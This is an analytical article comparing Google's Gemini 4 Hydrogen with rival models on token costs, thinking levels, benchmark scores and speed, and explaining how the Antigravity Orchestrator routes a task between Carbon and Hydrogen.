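The thinking level affects the cost of every call an agent makes. Each turn of Aleinikov's ten-turn session costs 5.7 cents, of which 4.5 cents is output. If a higher level doubled the output, a turn would cost 10.2 cents, and the extra reasoning would save money only if it prevented enough wasted steps for the agent to finish in five turns instead of ten. If a lower level halved the output, a turn would cost about 3.5 cents, and the agent could take up to 16 turns without exceeding the cost of the original ten.

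### What the Intelligence Index measures

The best evidence on how many tokens Hydrogen uses across many jobs comes from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The current version, 5.0, combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives these weights:

| Category | Tests | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 25% |
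| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | 25% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt (10%) | 25% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | 25% |

Only a quarter of the score comes from coding. FrontierCode has 132 tasks that involve changing open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks at the command line. The rest of the score covers work such as preparing office documents, solving physics problems and answering factual questions. A model could therefore gain three points overall by scoring 12 points higher on coding alone, or by improving only on the other tasks.

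In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a cost-per-task figure, calculated by dividing the total cost of running a model through the index by the number of tasks. By September, it labelled the figure a weighted average on its model page *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*.

The weighting matters because 3,000 of the index's 5,156 questions come from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge without tools. In a plain average, these quick questions would greatly lower the cost per task. At xhigh, Hydrogen used 304 million output tokens, which cost $2,280, or about 44 cents per question. Input adds to that, but in Argon's run it only about doubled the bill. Artificial Analysis puts Hydrogen's cost at $3.16 per task, which suggests that it weights long agent jobs much more heavily than a plain average would. That makes the figure more relevant to agentic coding, although most of the weight still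 falls on other kinds of work.

### The price of three more points

At the high thinking level, Hydrogen scores 51 and costs $1.87 per task. At xhigh, it scores 54 and costs $3.16. Aleinikov calculates this as 69% more money for three more points, though the scores are given as whole numbers, so the real gain could be from two to four points.

The 304 million output tokens at xhigh are about four times the median of 73 million for comparable models. Artificial Analysis includes non-reasoning models in this kind of comparison, which lowers the median, but Hydrogen still uses a lot of tokens. If token use fell in proportion to cost from xhigh to high, the run at high used about 180 million tokens, still two and a half times the median.

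Google's models had this tendency before Hydrogen. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on an earlier version of the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score with an average of 27,000.

Whether xhigh is worth $1.29 more per task depends on what happens when the model fails. If a developer has to step in, $1.29 is very little, because someone paid $80 an hour earns that in about a minute. If a program instead runs a thousand small jobs overnight, checks each result automatically and retries the failures, xhigh adds about $1,290 and lowers the cost per success only if it succeeds 69% more often than high. For example, a model that succeeded half the time at high would have to succeed 84.5% of the time at xhigh. The index doesn't measure success rate, but a three-point gain doesn't suggest an improvement nearly that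 large.

More reasoning can also make results worse. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh on GDP.pdf, a test with questions about long documents. The test has only 100 tasks, so part of that drop could be chance. Artificial Analysis' article on the release of GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) reports that this model also scored three points higher on coding-agent tests at xhigh than at max, its top setting. Hydrogen might not behave like either model, but its highest level may not be the best one for a particular job.

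### Carbon, Neon and Sonnet 5.5

For every model in this table, output costs five times as much as uncached input, and cached input costs a twentieth as much. Each model's prices are therefore a fixed multiple of Hydrogen's. The last column shows each bill recalculated at Hydrogen's prices, so any remaining differences come from token use. All scores are from version 5.0 of the index.

| Model and level | Score | Cost per task | Same tokens at Hydrogen's prices |
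|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 | $3.22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 | $2.91 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 60 | under $3.88 | under $1.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 55 | $10.02 | $7.52 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, xhigh | 54 | $3.16 | $3.16 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, high | 51 | $1.87 | $1.87 |

The last column implies that Neon at xhigh used about 11% more tokens overall than Carbon. Artificial Analysis found that it used about 15% more output tokens, which is close enough for this method to be useful as a rough comparison.

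Hydrogen at xhigh costs 59% less per task than Carbon. It uses about 9% more tokens, but it would have to use 2.67 times as many to cost the same, so it keeps nearly all of the saving from its lower token prices. In November, when Carbon was half price, a Carbon task cost about $3.88 and Hydrogen's saving was only 19%. At high, Hydrogen uses about 36% fewer tokens than Carbon, so it saves more per task than the difference in token prices alone, though it scores nine points lower.

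One developer's bills fit the second of these comparisons. 飞野 and 四月 describe a test in which a developer called Tony asked both models for a 3D scene of a ship sailing between glaciers. Hydrogen's version cost $4.27. Carbon's cost $8.83 at the promotional rate and would cost $17.66 at December prices. At Hydrogen's prices, Carbon's tokens would have cost $6.62, so Hydrogen again used about 36% fewer tokens. This was a single job, so the match may be a coincidence.

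Neon is a more serious competitor. At high, it matches Carbon's score for less than half the cost, or under $3.88 per task. Hydrogen costs $3.16 at xhigh, so a developer considering raising it from high to xhigh could instead switch to Neon at high and score six points higher for at most 72 cents more per task. On these figures, the case for Hydrogen is strongest at its default level, where it costs $1.87 per task and Neon could cost up to about twice as much.

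Hydrogen compares most favorably with Sonnet 5.5. At their highest thinking levels, the two models are one point apart, but Sonnet costs more than three times as much per task. Token prices explain only a small part of the cost gap. Sonnet appears to use about 2.4 times as many tokens, although Anthropic's charge for writing to the cache may account for some of the difference.

Google's own write charge will narrow the gap slightly from 12 January. If Hydrogen stores about as much text, relative to its other token use, as Argon did, the charge will add around 9% to its bills, raising the cost per task to about $2.04 at high and $3.45 at xhigh.

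### GPT-6.1 Sol and the complaint about gluttony

Against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Hydrogen's lower token price doesn't save money. Sol's cached input has the same 95% discount, so Hydrogen is 25% cheaper for every kind of token. But Sol averages $0.74 per task on the index. Hydrogen at xhigh costs 4.3 times as much, and its token use must be higher still to produce that bill at lower prices:

($3.16 ÷ $0.74) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 5.7

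If every kind of token rises by the same proportion, Hydrogen uses roughly 5.7 times as many tokens as Sol. At the high thinking level, it costs 2.5 times as much as Sol and uses about 3.4 times as many tokens. Hydrogen is cheaper only if it uses less than 1.33 times as many tokens as Sol, and it uses far more than that at both levels.

Hydrogen may have used a different mix of tokens from Sol, for example by reading about as much but writing far more. If output made up half of Sol's bill and accounted for all of the difference in cost, Hydrogen at xhigh would have written more than ten times as much as Sol. Sol's total bill is lower whatever the mix.

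Sol's lower bill matters because Sol is probably not a much weaker model than Hydrogen. On the previous version of the index, Sol scored 52 at its max level, one point behind Argon. On the current version, Digital Matters gives Argon 50 and Hydrogen 51 at high. The two versions use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Sol is similar in general ability to Hydrogen at its default level. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra also scores 51 at max on the current version and costs less than Hydrogen does at xhigh.

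The main complaint in LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) is that Hydrogen uses too many tokens. The French technology outlet blames the model's written chain of thought, but adds that this reasoning is now easier to read. The outlet still considers Hydrogen a worthwhile replacement for Gemini 3.8 Flash and says it comes close to Sonnet 5.5 and Sol.

A developer who can read an agent's reasoning can see when it is about to fix the wrong function and stop it before it wastes another ten turns. But this only helps when someone is watching, and many agent jobs run unattended.

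飞野 and 四月 report that Hydrogen costs less than a third as much as Sonnet 5.5 for nearly the same score, which is the obvious reply to LeMagIT. This is true, but when Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 in September, Artificial Analysis said the model used more output tokens per task than any other it had measured. Costing less than Sonnet therefore doesn't make Hydrogen economical in general, and LeMagIT's criticism holds up well when Hydrogen is compared with Sol.

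OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol five days after Hydrogen, and Artificial Analysis says they occupy most of the Pareto frontier for cost per task. A model is on that frontier if no cheaper model scores as well. Hydrogen could still be on it too, but developers who can use any company's model now have strong alternatives at many prices.

### Low and medium

A developer can spend less on Hydrogen by lowering the thinking level, but Aleinikov warns that low and medium noticeably weaken its reasoning when a change involves several files. To rename a function, for example, the model has to account for every file that uses the old name, and it is more likely to miss one when it reasons less. That risk doesn't apply to an edit confined to one place, such as fixing a typo in an error message.

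This warning is an engineer's judgement from practice, not a measured score, and it doesn't show how large the drop is compared with the money saved. The saving could easily be worth it. If medium cost 30% less per attempt, each success would still cost less as long as the success rate fell by less than 30%. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks at high could fall to 43% at medium and still be slightly cheaper per success, if failures were easy to detect and cost nothing to clean up.

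Google's migration guide, which Firerun quotes, advises developers to test medium and high on their own tasks. Testing on twenty old bugs with known fixes would cost about $37 at high if each cost as much as an average index task, and probably less at medium. A trial that small would reveal only large differences in success rate, but would give a useful estimate of the difference in cost.

The choice of level also matters to subscribers, who don't pay by the token. Aleinikov says that xhigh uses up subscription quotas faster. A subscriber might get a better answer to one hard problem but then have to wait for the quota to reset before starting the next.

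### Much cheaper models

Some models cost far less per task than either Hydrogen or Sol. Willison described a chart from Artificial Analysis on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about 2.8 cents per task. Hydrogen's $1.87 is about 67 times as much. The chart used an older version of the index, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Hydrogen's, and its tasks may have been shorter. Still, the difference in tests probably doesn't explain most of the cost gap.

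On the chart Willison described, models such as MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K2.6 cost roughly 28 cents per task, which is about ten times as much as DeepSeek's but less than a sixth of Hydrogen's cost. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so hosting services can compete on price, which they can't do for Hydrogen.

A very cheap model can be worth using even if it succeeds less often than Hydrogen. If it cost a tenth as much per attempt and succeeded half as often, each success would cost a fifth as much, as long as a program could detect the failures. If a developer had to find them by hand, the developer's time could easily cost more than the saving.

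## How well and how fast it codes

Cheap attempts save money only if enough of them succeed. Benchmark scores are the best available estimate of Hydrogen's success rate, but Google ran most of the published tests itself and chose which results to release.

### Google's coding results

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks at the command line, such as getting a broken program to build. The model chooses and runs the commands, and a script checks the result. On version 4.1, Hydrogen scored 57% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.2%, according to Google results reported by Rojas. If version 4.1 has about as many tasks as version 4.0, which has 66, luck could easily move Hydrogen's score by 12 points in either direction, but it is very unlikely to produce a 39-point lead.

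That is a big improvement on Flash, but it doesn't show where Hydrogen stands among its competitors. Scores from other versions of Terminal-Bench don't help much, because the versions differ widely. In Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDKとClaude Code*, which compares two coding agents, 3.8 Flash scores 81% on version 2.1, more than four times its score on 4.1. On version 4.0, Anthropic reports 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 64% for Carbon. Both scores are higher than Hydrogen's 57%, but some of the difference could come from the tasks or the harness.

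Google compared Hydrogen directly with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra on several other tests. In SWE-sweep, the model has to find programming problems as well as fix them. In Agents' Last Exam, it carries out professional jobs from start to finish. AutomationBench-AA covers automated workflows that the model completes by using software tools. 飞野 and 四月 give these scores:

| Test | Hydrogen | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
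|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-sweep | 13.5% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 71.6% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 76.1% | 71.8% | 60.2% |

SWE-sweep is the closest of the three to everyday coding. Hydrogen succeeded more than twice as often as Terra and more than four times as often as Sonnet, but it still failed on 86.5% of the tasks. A developer who asks any of these models to find what is wrong with a program should expect it to fail most of the time. If each retry had the same chance of success, Hydrogen would need about seven attempts per solved problem, Terra 17 and Sonnet 32.

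Hydrogen's other leads vary in strength. If Agents' Last Exam marks each task right or wrong, it would take nearly 5,000 tasks to distinguish Hydrogen's 1.8-point lead over Terra from luck at the usual 95% confidence level. The 4.3-point lead over Sonnet on AutomationBench-AA would take about 800 tasks. On SWE-sweep, 110 tasks would be enough to separate Hydrogen from both rivals.

*제미나이 4 하이드로젠, 터미널벤치 18.2%에서 57%로…속도 2.5배 빨라졌다* (송, 2026) reports that Hydrogen also came fifth in Agent Arena, which covers in-depth research, data analysis and searching large codebases. That is a good result for a cheaper-tier model, though the ranking also reflects work other than coding.

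### Where Hydrogen trails

Hydrogen trailed its competitors on some of the tests Google reported. Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher on OSWorld 2.1, which tests operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Sonnet and Terra both beat Hydrogen on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which covers scientific research at the command line. For a developer who writes data-analysis code for a laboratory, the Terminal-Bench-Science result is probably more relevant than the AutomationBench-AA result.

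The gap in computer use is wider against Claude Opus 5.5. Aleinikov gives 77.6% for Hydrogen and 87.2% for Opus on an offline version of OSWorld, so Hydrogen fails 1.75 times as often. The gap grows when a job has several parts. If failures are independent, Hydrogen would complete all of three such tasks 47% of the time and Opus 66%.

This matters for coding when an agent has to test what it has built. A test script can check whether a function returns the right date, but checking a calendar app may mean opening it, clicking through to February and looking at the page. An agent that often clicks the wrong thing could report false bugs or miss real ones.

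Aleinikov concludes that Hydrogen closes more than 90% of the benchmark gap with Opus for 37% of the token price. The 90% figure seems to come from dividing Hydrogen's 54 on the Intelligence Index by Opus's 58, which gives 93%. But that is a share of Opus's score, not of a gap between the two models, and a model can have 93% of another's score while failing at most of the jobs that make the stronger model worth paying for. Aleinikov is more careful in his practical advice, where he recommends keeping Opus for ambiguous design decisions and the hardest computer-use work.

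### The Coding Agent Index

Independent coding results would be stronger evidence than Google's own. The most useful source would be Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which scores a model and a harness together. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index covers answering questions about a code repository, building features and fixing bugs, and terminal-heavy work. The agents work on each task from start to finish, and Artificial Analysis records the cost and time as well as the score.

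When Neon came out, Artificial Analysis published results for it and its closest competitors, but not for Hydrogen. The results include Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and show what the best agents cost. Neon and Carbon ran in Antigravity's command-line tool, and the two Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

| Model and level | Coding Agent Index, November | Cost per task |
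|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $12.61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 55 | – |

Older results can't reliably show where Hydrogen would place on the Artificial Analysis index, because the index seems to have changed too much. In October, Opus scored 62 and Carbon scored 59. Three weeks later, both scores were four points lower, and a change in the index is a likelier explanation than two companies' models getting worse by the same amount.

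The score for 3.8 Flash changed much more. In Google's Antigravity developer kit, Flash at its high setting scored 59 on version 1.4 of the index. The same combination scores 33 on version 2.0 in Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDK vs. Opencode*. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scores 49 on version 2.0 in another harness, Opencode. Using Flash's old 59 in the table above would make it look as if Google's September budget model codes as well as Neon.

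Hydrogen probably ranks between Flash and Carbon at coding, as it does on the Intelligence Index. That range is wide, from a model that needs constant supervision to one nearly as good as Google's best.

### Developers' accounts

Developers have been enthusiastic about Hydrogen, mostly because of its speed. Aleinikov writes that people who try it alongside Opus 5.5 find it fast enough to change their daily habits, and its code surprisingly close in quality to Opus 5.5's.

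In the most impressive account, Riley reports that Andrew Carr, chief scientist of the 3D animation startup Cartwheel, said Hydrogen caught two problems with an approach that had kept his team stuck for 10 days. Such help would justify almost any token price, since 10 days of a team's time costs thousands of dollars. But Google chose which testers to quote, and it had no reason to include any whose problems Hydrogen missed.

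飞野 and 四月 describe a developer, Marcel, who asked for an animated drawing of a pelican cycling through five changing seasons. Hydrogen took 5 minutes and Fable 5.2 took about 25. For Tony's 3D scene of a ship among glaciers, Hydrogen took 1 hour 23 minutes 40 seconds and Carbon took 2 hours 39 minutes 10 seconds. Another user made a canyon flying game with generated terrain, moving water and 25 scoring gates.

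Projects like these show that Hydrogen can write a substantial graphics program, and people can judge the results by eye. But they don't test most of what makes professional coding difficult. A pelican animation doesn't have to be maintained or fit into 100,000 lines of other people's code. Small errors also matter less in a picture, where a ship can clip slightly through the ice, than in a payment program, where charging the wrong customer once in a thousand times would be a serious failure. People also tend to share the attempts that worked.

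Developers who use Sonnet 5.5 or Terra have good reason to try Hydrogen on real work. 飞野 and 四月 go further and conclude that it can directly replace either model for people who depend on them, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The demonstrations they describe compare Hydrogen with Carbon and Fable, and the individual test scores against Sonnet and Terra come from Google. Hydrogen scores between Sonnet and Terra on the independent Intelligence Index when each model runs at its highest thinking level, but most of that index isn't coding.

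### The claim that it is 2.5 times faster

Google says Hydrogen at its default level, high, finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash. The claim is about the time to finish a whole task, which depends on how much text the model generates as well as how quickly it generates it:

speed-up = (old tokens ÷ new tokens) × (new tokens per second ÷ old tokens per second)

송 reports that Google's partners found Hydrogen 2 to 2.8 times faster than Flash in their trials, with 12% to 23% fewer tokens. Using 23% fewer tokens would by itself make a job only 1.3 times faster. If those savings applied to output, Hydrogen must also have generated text about 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as Flash. So most of the gain came from faster generation, which could speed up or slow down as the load on Google's servers changes.

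The comparison also depends on Flash's thinking level. Rojas, Riley and 송 all give Hydrogen's level but not Flash's, which was medium by default. Artificial Analysis' *Google*, which covers models that Google serves, including some of Anthropic's, gives independent timings for both. The last column below shows the wait before the answer begins, including reasoning time.

| Model and level | Intelligence Index | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer token |
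|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, low | 27 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, medium | 41 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, high | 51 | 8.9 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, xhigh | 54 | 16.4 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 30 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 31 | 15.9 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 44 | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 55 | 9.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 60 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
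| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 32.8 | 69.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 55 | 31.8 | 242.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | 24.9 | 328.4 |

Hydrogen is 1.8 times as fast as Flash with both models at high, and 1.4 times as fast when Flash is at medium. Both figures are well below Google's 2.5, although Artificial Analysis used different tasks, most of which aren't coding.

In another way, Google's figure understates Hydrogen's advantage. At high, Hydrogen is not only faster than Flash but also scores 20 points more. A developer satisfied with Flash could set Hydrogen to medium, which scores 10 points higher than Flash at high and finishes more than four times as fast. Flash at high also cost $7.77 per task, over four times as much as Hydrogen. Even at Flash's January prices, that suggests Hydrogen used less than half as many tokens, a much larger reduction than the partners found.

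At xhigh, Hydrogen loses its speed advantage and takes slightly longer than Flash at high. It still takes about half as long as Sonnet 5.5 at max, which scores one point more.

Neon at medium scores 55 in 9.1 minutes for $1.90 per task, while Hydrogen at high scores 51 in 8.9 minutes for $1.87. This leaves little reason to choose Hydrogen at its default level, even though it compares well with Neon at high. Neon at low also scores three points more than Hydrogen at medium, in about the same time. Hydrogen could still be better at coding than its overall score suggests, and free users of AI Studio can use it there but not Neon. But a paying developer should test Neon at a lower level before choosing Hydrogen.

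Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing a task's output tokens by the model's output speed, so the figure excludes the time an agent spends waiting for builds and tests. If that wait were five minutes with either model, a job would take 13.9 minutes with Hydrogen at high and 20.9 with Flash at high, making Hydrogen 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.8.

The value of the time saved depends on what the developer does while waiting. If the developer is paid $80 an hour, seven idle minutes cost $9.33, far more than the tokens. If the developer reviews other code while waiting, or the agent runs overnight, the time saved may be worth very little.

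### Conflicting speed readings

Published measurements of Hydrogen's speed seem to disagree, especially on the time to the first token. The Paris web agency DualMedia collected two from November. Models.fyi, a site that tracks AI models, recorded 0.40 seconds to the first token and 150 tokens per second. Another site, Temperature2, used Artificial Analysis data for the xhigh level and reported 62.31 seconds to the first token and 201 tokens per second.

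The two waits differ by a factor of more than 150, most likely because they are measurements of different things. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the time to the first token from the time to the first answer token. If a model returns its reasoning as it works, the first measurement ends when the reasoning begins, while the second includes all of the reasoning. It is therefore plausible that Hydrogen starts reasoning after 0.40 seconds and starts its answer after a minute at xhigh, a level for which the table above gives 48 seconds.

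The longer wait is the one that matters for an agent, because the harness can't open a file until the model has finished reasoning and output the request. If every turn had the 20.4-second wait that Artificial Analysis measured at the high setting, ten turns would include more than three minutes of waiting, compared with about two at medium. Google recommends medium for interactive work where delays matter, according to DualMedia.

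The differences in token rates are easier to explain, since rates vary with the load on Google's servers and the kind of request. Willison's pelican drawing works out at about 280 tokens per second. All three Hydrogen rates are well above the 110 that Artificial Analysis reports for Neon and the 57 it reports for Carbon. Hydrogen is fast, but Neon can finish in about the same time by generating fewer tokens.

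### The cost of a correct result

Neither a score nor a speed shows whether Hydrogen saves money. For that, the success rate has to go into the cost. Suppose each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *s*, the developer notices every failure, and each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Let *N* be the average number of attempts needed. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *s* it fails and the developer is back at the start, so

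*N* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*N*

which gives *N* = 1/*s*. The cost per success is therefore *a*/*s*.

Aleinikov's ten-turn session costs $0.57 with Hydrogen and $1.52 with Opus 5.5. Hydrogen is cheaper per success if

0.57/*s*(Hydrogen) < 1.52/*s*(Opus)

or, rearranged, if its success rate is more than 0.57/1.52 = 37.5% of Opus's. If Opus succeeds on 80% of tasks, Hydrogen only has to succeed on more than 30%. On this calculation the third premise, that Hydrogen succeeds often enough, looks easy to satisfy.

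If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of *h*, the cost per success becomes (*a* + *h*)/*s*. Because *h* is the same for both models, the price difference matters less and the success rate matters more.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Success rate Hydrogen needs, as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|
| $0 | 37.5% |
| $1 | 62% |
| $5 | 85% |
| $10 | 92% |
| $20 | 96% |

Ten dollars pays for seven and a half minutes of a reviewer's time at $80 an hour, which isn't long to read through a change to several files. At that price per review, if Opus succeeds on 80% of tasks, Hydrogen has to succeed on more than 73%.

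The computer-use scores fall between these two cases, with Hydrogen succeeding 89% as often as Opus. If coding sessions succeeded at the same rates, each success would cost $0.73 with Hydrogen and $1.74 with Opus if checking were free, but $13.62 with Hydrogen and $13.21 with Opus if checking cost $10 per attempt. The two break even when checking costs about $7.11 per attempt, or a little over five minutes of that person's time. OSWorld isn't a coding test, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a fairly small gap in reliability can cancel out a large discount on tokens.

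The Coding Agent Index also gives a rough target success rate for Hydrogen. If Neon's score of 59 at xhigh means it succeeds on 59% of tasks, its cost of $6.86 per task comes to $11.63 per success. On the Intelligence Index, Hydrogen at high costs 29% as much per task as Neon at xhigh. If that ratio held for coding, Hydrogen would cost about $2 per task and be cheaper per success than Neon if it succeeded on more than 17% of tasks. If checking added $10 per task, Hydrogen would need to succeed on more than 42%. Hydrogen costs almost as much per task as Neon at medium, so it would have to succeed about as often, whatever the cost of checking.

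Retries are rarely as independent as the formula assumes, because a model will fail on some bugs every time. Suppose Hydrogen always solves 60 out of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. If the developer retries each failed task once before giving up, 60 successes take 140 attempts. At $0.57 per attempt, each success costs $1.33, compared with $0.95 under the formula. A developer can avoid much of this waste by passing a task to a stronger model after the first failure.

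Failures that nobody notices are more serious. Suppose Hydrogen succeeds 60% of the time and Opus 80%, the project's automated tests catch 90% of wrong answers, and the developer retries until a change passes. About 6.3% of Hydrogen's accepted changes would then contain a hidden fault, compared with 2.4% of Opus's. If each fault cost $100 to repair, that would add $6.25 to the average accepted change with Hydrogen and $2.44 with Opus. The $3.81 difference is about four times what Hydrogen saves on tokens. These rates are invented, but the result would hold for many realistic ones, because fixing a bug after release usually costs far more than a coding session.

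## How Orchestrator switches between Carbon and Hydrogen

Orchestrator automatically routes work between Hydrogen and Carbon in the middle of a task. Without it, a developer would have to do this by hand, for example by giving Carbon a bug that Hydrogen failed to fix. Developers select Orchestrator from Antigravity's model menu, where it is listed as "Orchestrator (Carbon)".

### The trouble with choosing from the first prompt

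A common way to save money with two models is to use a static router, a program that chooses one model for a whole task based on the first prompt. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, by Google's Antigravity team, argues that static routers break down as agents work for longer. A long task needs different levels of ability at different stages, and often nobody knows which stages are hard until the work is under way.

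Suppose a program misreads dates, and the prompt says only that some invoices show the wrong date. The cause could be a swapped day and month, which takes one line to fix, or a regional setting in another file. The router can't tell which from the prompt. If it classifies the task as easy, Hydrogen may get a problem it can't solve. If it classifies the task as hard, the developer pays Carbon's price for every step, including running the tests and correcting a typo.

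Suppose the fix takes 30 turns, and only six of them are hard. With the token counts in Aleinikov's session, a turn costs 15.2 cents with Carbon and 5.7 cents with Hydrogen. The whole job costs $4.56 with Carbon, or $1.71 with Hydrogen if Hydrogen can finish it. Using Carbon for the six hard turns and Hydrogen for the other 24 costs $2.28, half as much as Carbon alone. That assumes switching costs nothing and each turn goes to the right model, so a real system will save less.

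### One bug fix under Orchestrator

葉 (2026), in *Google Antigravity推Orchestrator 實現AI模型動態切換*, describes how Orchestrator divides the work. Carbon investigates and plans, then Hydrogen edits the code and runs the tests. If Hydrogen gets stuck, Carbon takes over again, examines the problem and corrects the plan. For the invoices, that could go as follows:

1. Carbon searches the program, reads the function that interprets dates and outputs a plan to correct it and add a test with a German invoice.
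2. Hydrogen edits the function, writes the test and runs it. The older tests pass, but the new one fails.
3. Hydrogen tries two more edits to the same function, and the same test fails both times.
4. Orchestrator brings Carbon back. Carbon processes the record of the failed attempts, looks outside the function and finds that the program loads its regional settings only after it has read the first invoice.
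5. Hydrogen moves the loading step according to the new plan, and all the tests pass.

Carbon may handle only a few turns in a job like this, but one of them solves the problem. Google describes the approach as "bidirectional", so the task can return to Hydrogen at step 5. If it could only move up to the stronger model, Carbon would do all the remaining work, including the routine test runs.

### Agent teams and models assigned by hand

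Antigravity also has a /swarm command, which Google released with Carbon two days before Orchestrator. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the command runs several named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Google intends it for very large jobs that need several working copies of a project at once. Users launched tens of thousands of swarms in the first couple of days.

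Orchestrator passes one evolving task between models, while a swarm runs several agents in parallel. A swarm might put one agent on the date function, another on the regional settings and a third on the invoice template. It could find the cause sooner, but each agent would read its own files and reprocess its own growing record on every call. For a bug with a single cause, most of that work would be wasted. Google says that using parallel frontier agents for every step of routine work is slow and uses up quota.

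mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) reports that an earlier Antigravity demonstration used 15,314 model calls, or about 165 per agent. Google offered that kind of team through the /teamwork-preview command and warned that users would exhaust their weekly quota within a couple of tasks, perhaps halfway through the first. The demonstration used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper tier, so a low token price doesn't make a large team economical.

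葉 says developers can use the Antigravity SDK, a kit for building agents in code, to assign models by hand within a multi-agent workflow. For example, a developer could write a program in which Carbon plans, Hydrogen edits and Carbon reviews every change to the payment code. This is more predictable than Orchestrator, but as with a static router, the developer has to guess in advance where the hard parts are. The developer could instead write a rule for when to call Carbon back, but that is the difficult part of building an orchestrator.

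### Who can use it and how quota works

Orchestrator launched only for Google AI Ultra subscribers, although Pro subscribers can use Hydrogen by itself in Antigravity. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) lists US prices of $99.99 and $199.99 a month for the two Ultra plans. Pro costs $19.99, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained*, so the cheapest plan with Orchestrator costs five times as much. Google expects to add more models and plans.

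Agentpedia reports that the Antigravity quota for Pro and Ultra refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit. After that, the subscriber can't use any remaining five-hour quota, but can wait, change models, upgrade or spend prepaid AI credits. The two Ultra plans allow 5 and 20 times as much Antigravity usage as Pro.

How much quota a task will use is hard to predict. Google (2025) said that usage is correlated with the "work done" by the agent, and that straightforward tasks use less than complex reasoning, but this is too vague to convert into tokens. Google's description does fit Orchestrator's aim of reserving the expensive model for reasoning that needs it.

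Carbon can use up a quota quickly. In *Two Hours of Carbon*, the programmer paddo (2026) ran four sessions in parallel on the $99.99 plan, with Carbon at medium. The quota ran out after two hours and four minutes, when 13 runs had finished and four were still in progress. Antigravity then showed a wait of just over two hours.

If Orchestrator had used 24% less quota and 19% less time per run, as Google reports, the same quota would have covered about 17 finished runs instead of 13, or about a third more. But the quota would have lasted only about eight minutes longer, because the agents would also have worked faster, so a subscriber who wants to avoid interruptions may barely notice the saving.

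The weekly limit can be the bigger obstacle. In *Tokenomics for Ultra*, a post on Google's developer forum, an Ultra subscriber reported using 77% of the weekly limit for Gemini models in two two-hour sessions, with plenty of the five-hour quota left. At that rate, the weekly allowance would last about 5.2 hours, and using 24% less quota per hour would extend that to 6.8 hours. This is one person's experience, and the post doesn't establish which Gemini model used most of the quota.

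### Google's 24% and 19%

AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with 1M-token context and Antigravity Orchestrator* (2026) attributes the figures for quota and time savings to Google. Reports differ on whether Google measured them on version 4.0 or 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, the command-line test. Version 4.1 is more likely, because 葉 gives that version, citing the technology site Unite.ai, and Google used it for the Hydrogen score it published on the same day. Artificial Analysis uses 4.0 in its own tests, so the two versions were easy to confuse.

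A more important uncertainty is whether Orchestrator succeeds about as often as Carbon. The savings are attractive if it does, but neither AlternativeTo nor 葉 gives a success rate. 葉 describes the baseline only as "traditional methods", which could mean Carbon alone or a static router. The calculations below assume Carbon alone, since that is the more natural comparison for a product advertised as saving frontier quota.

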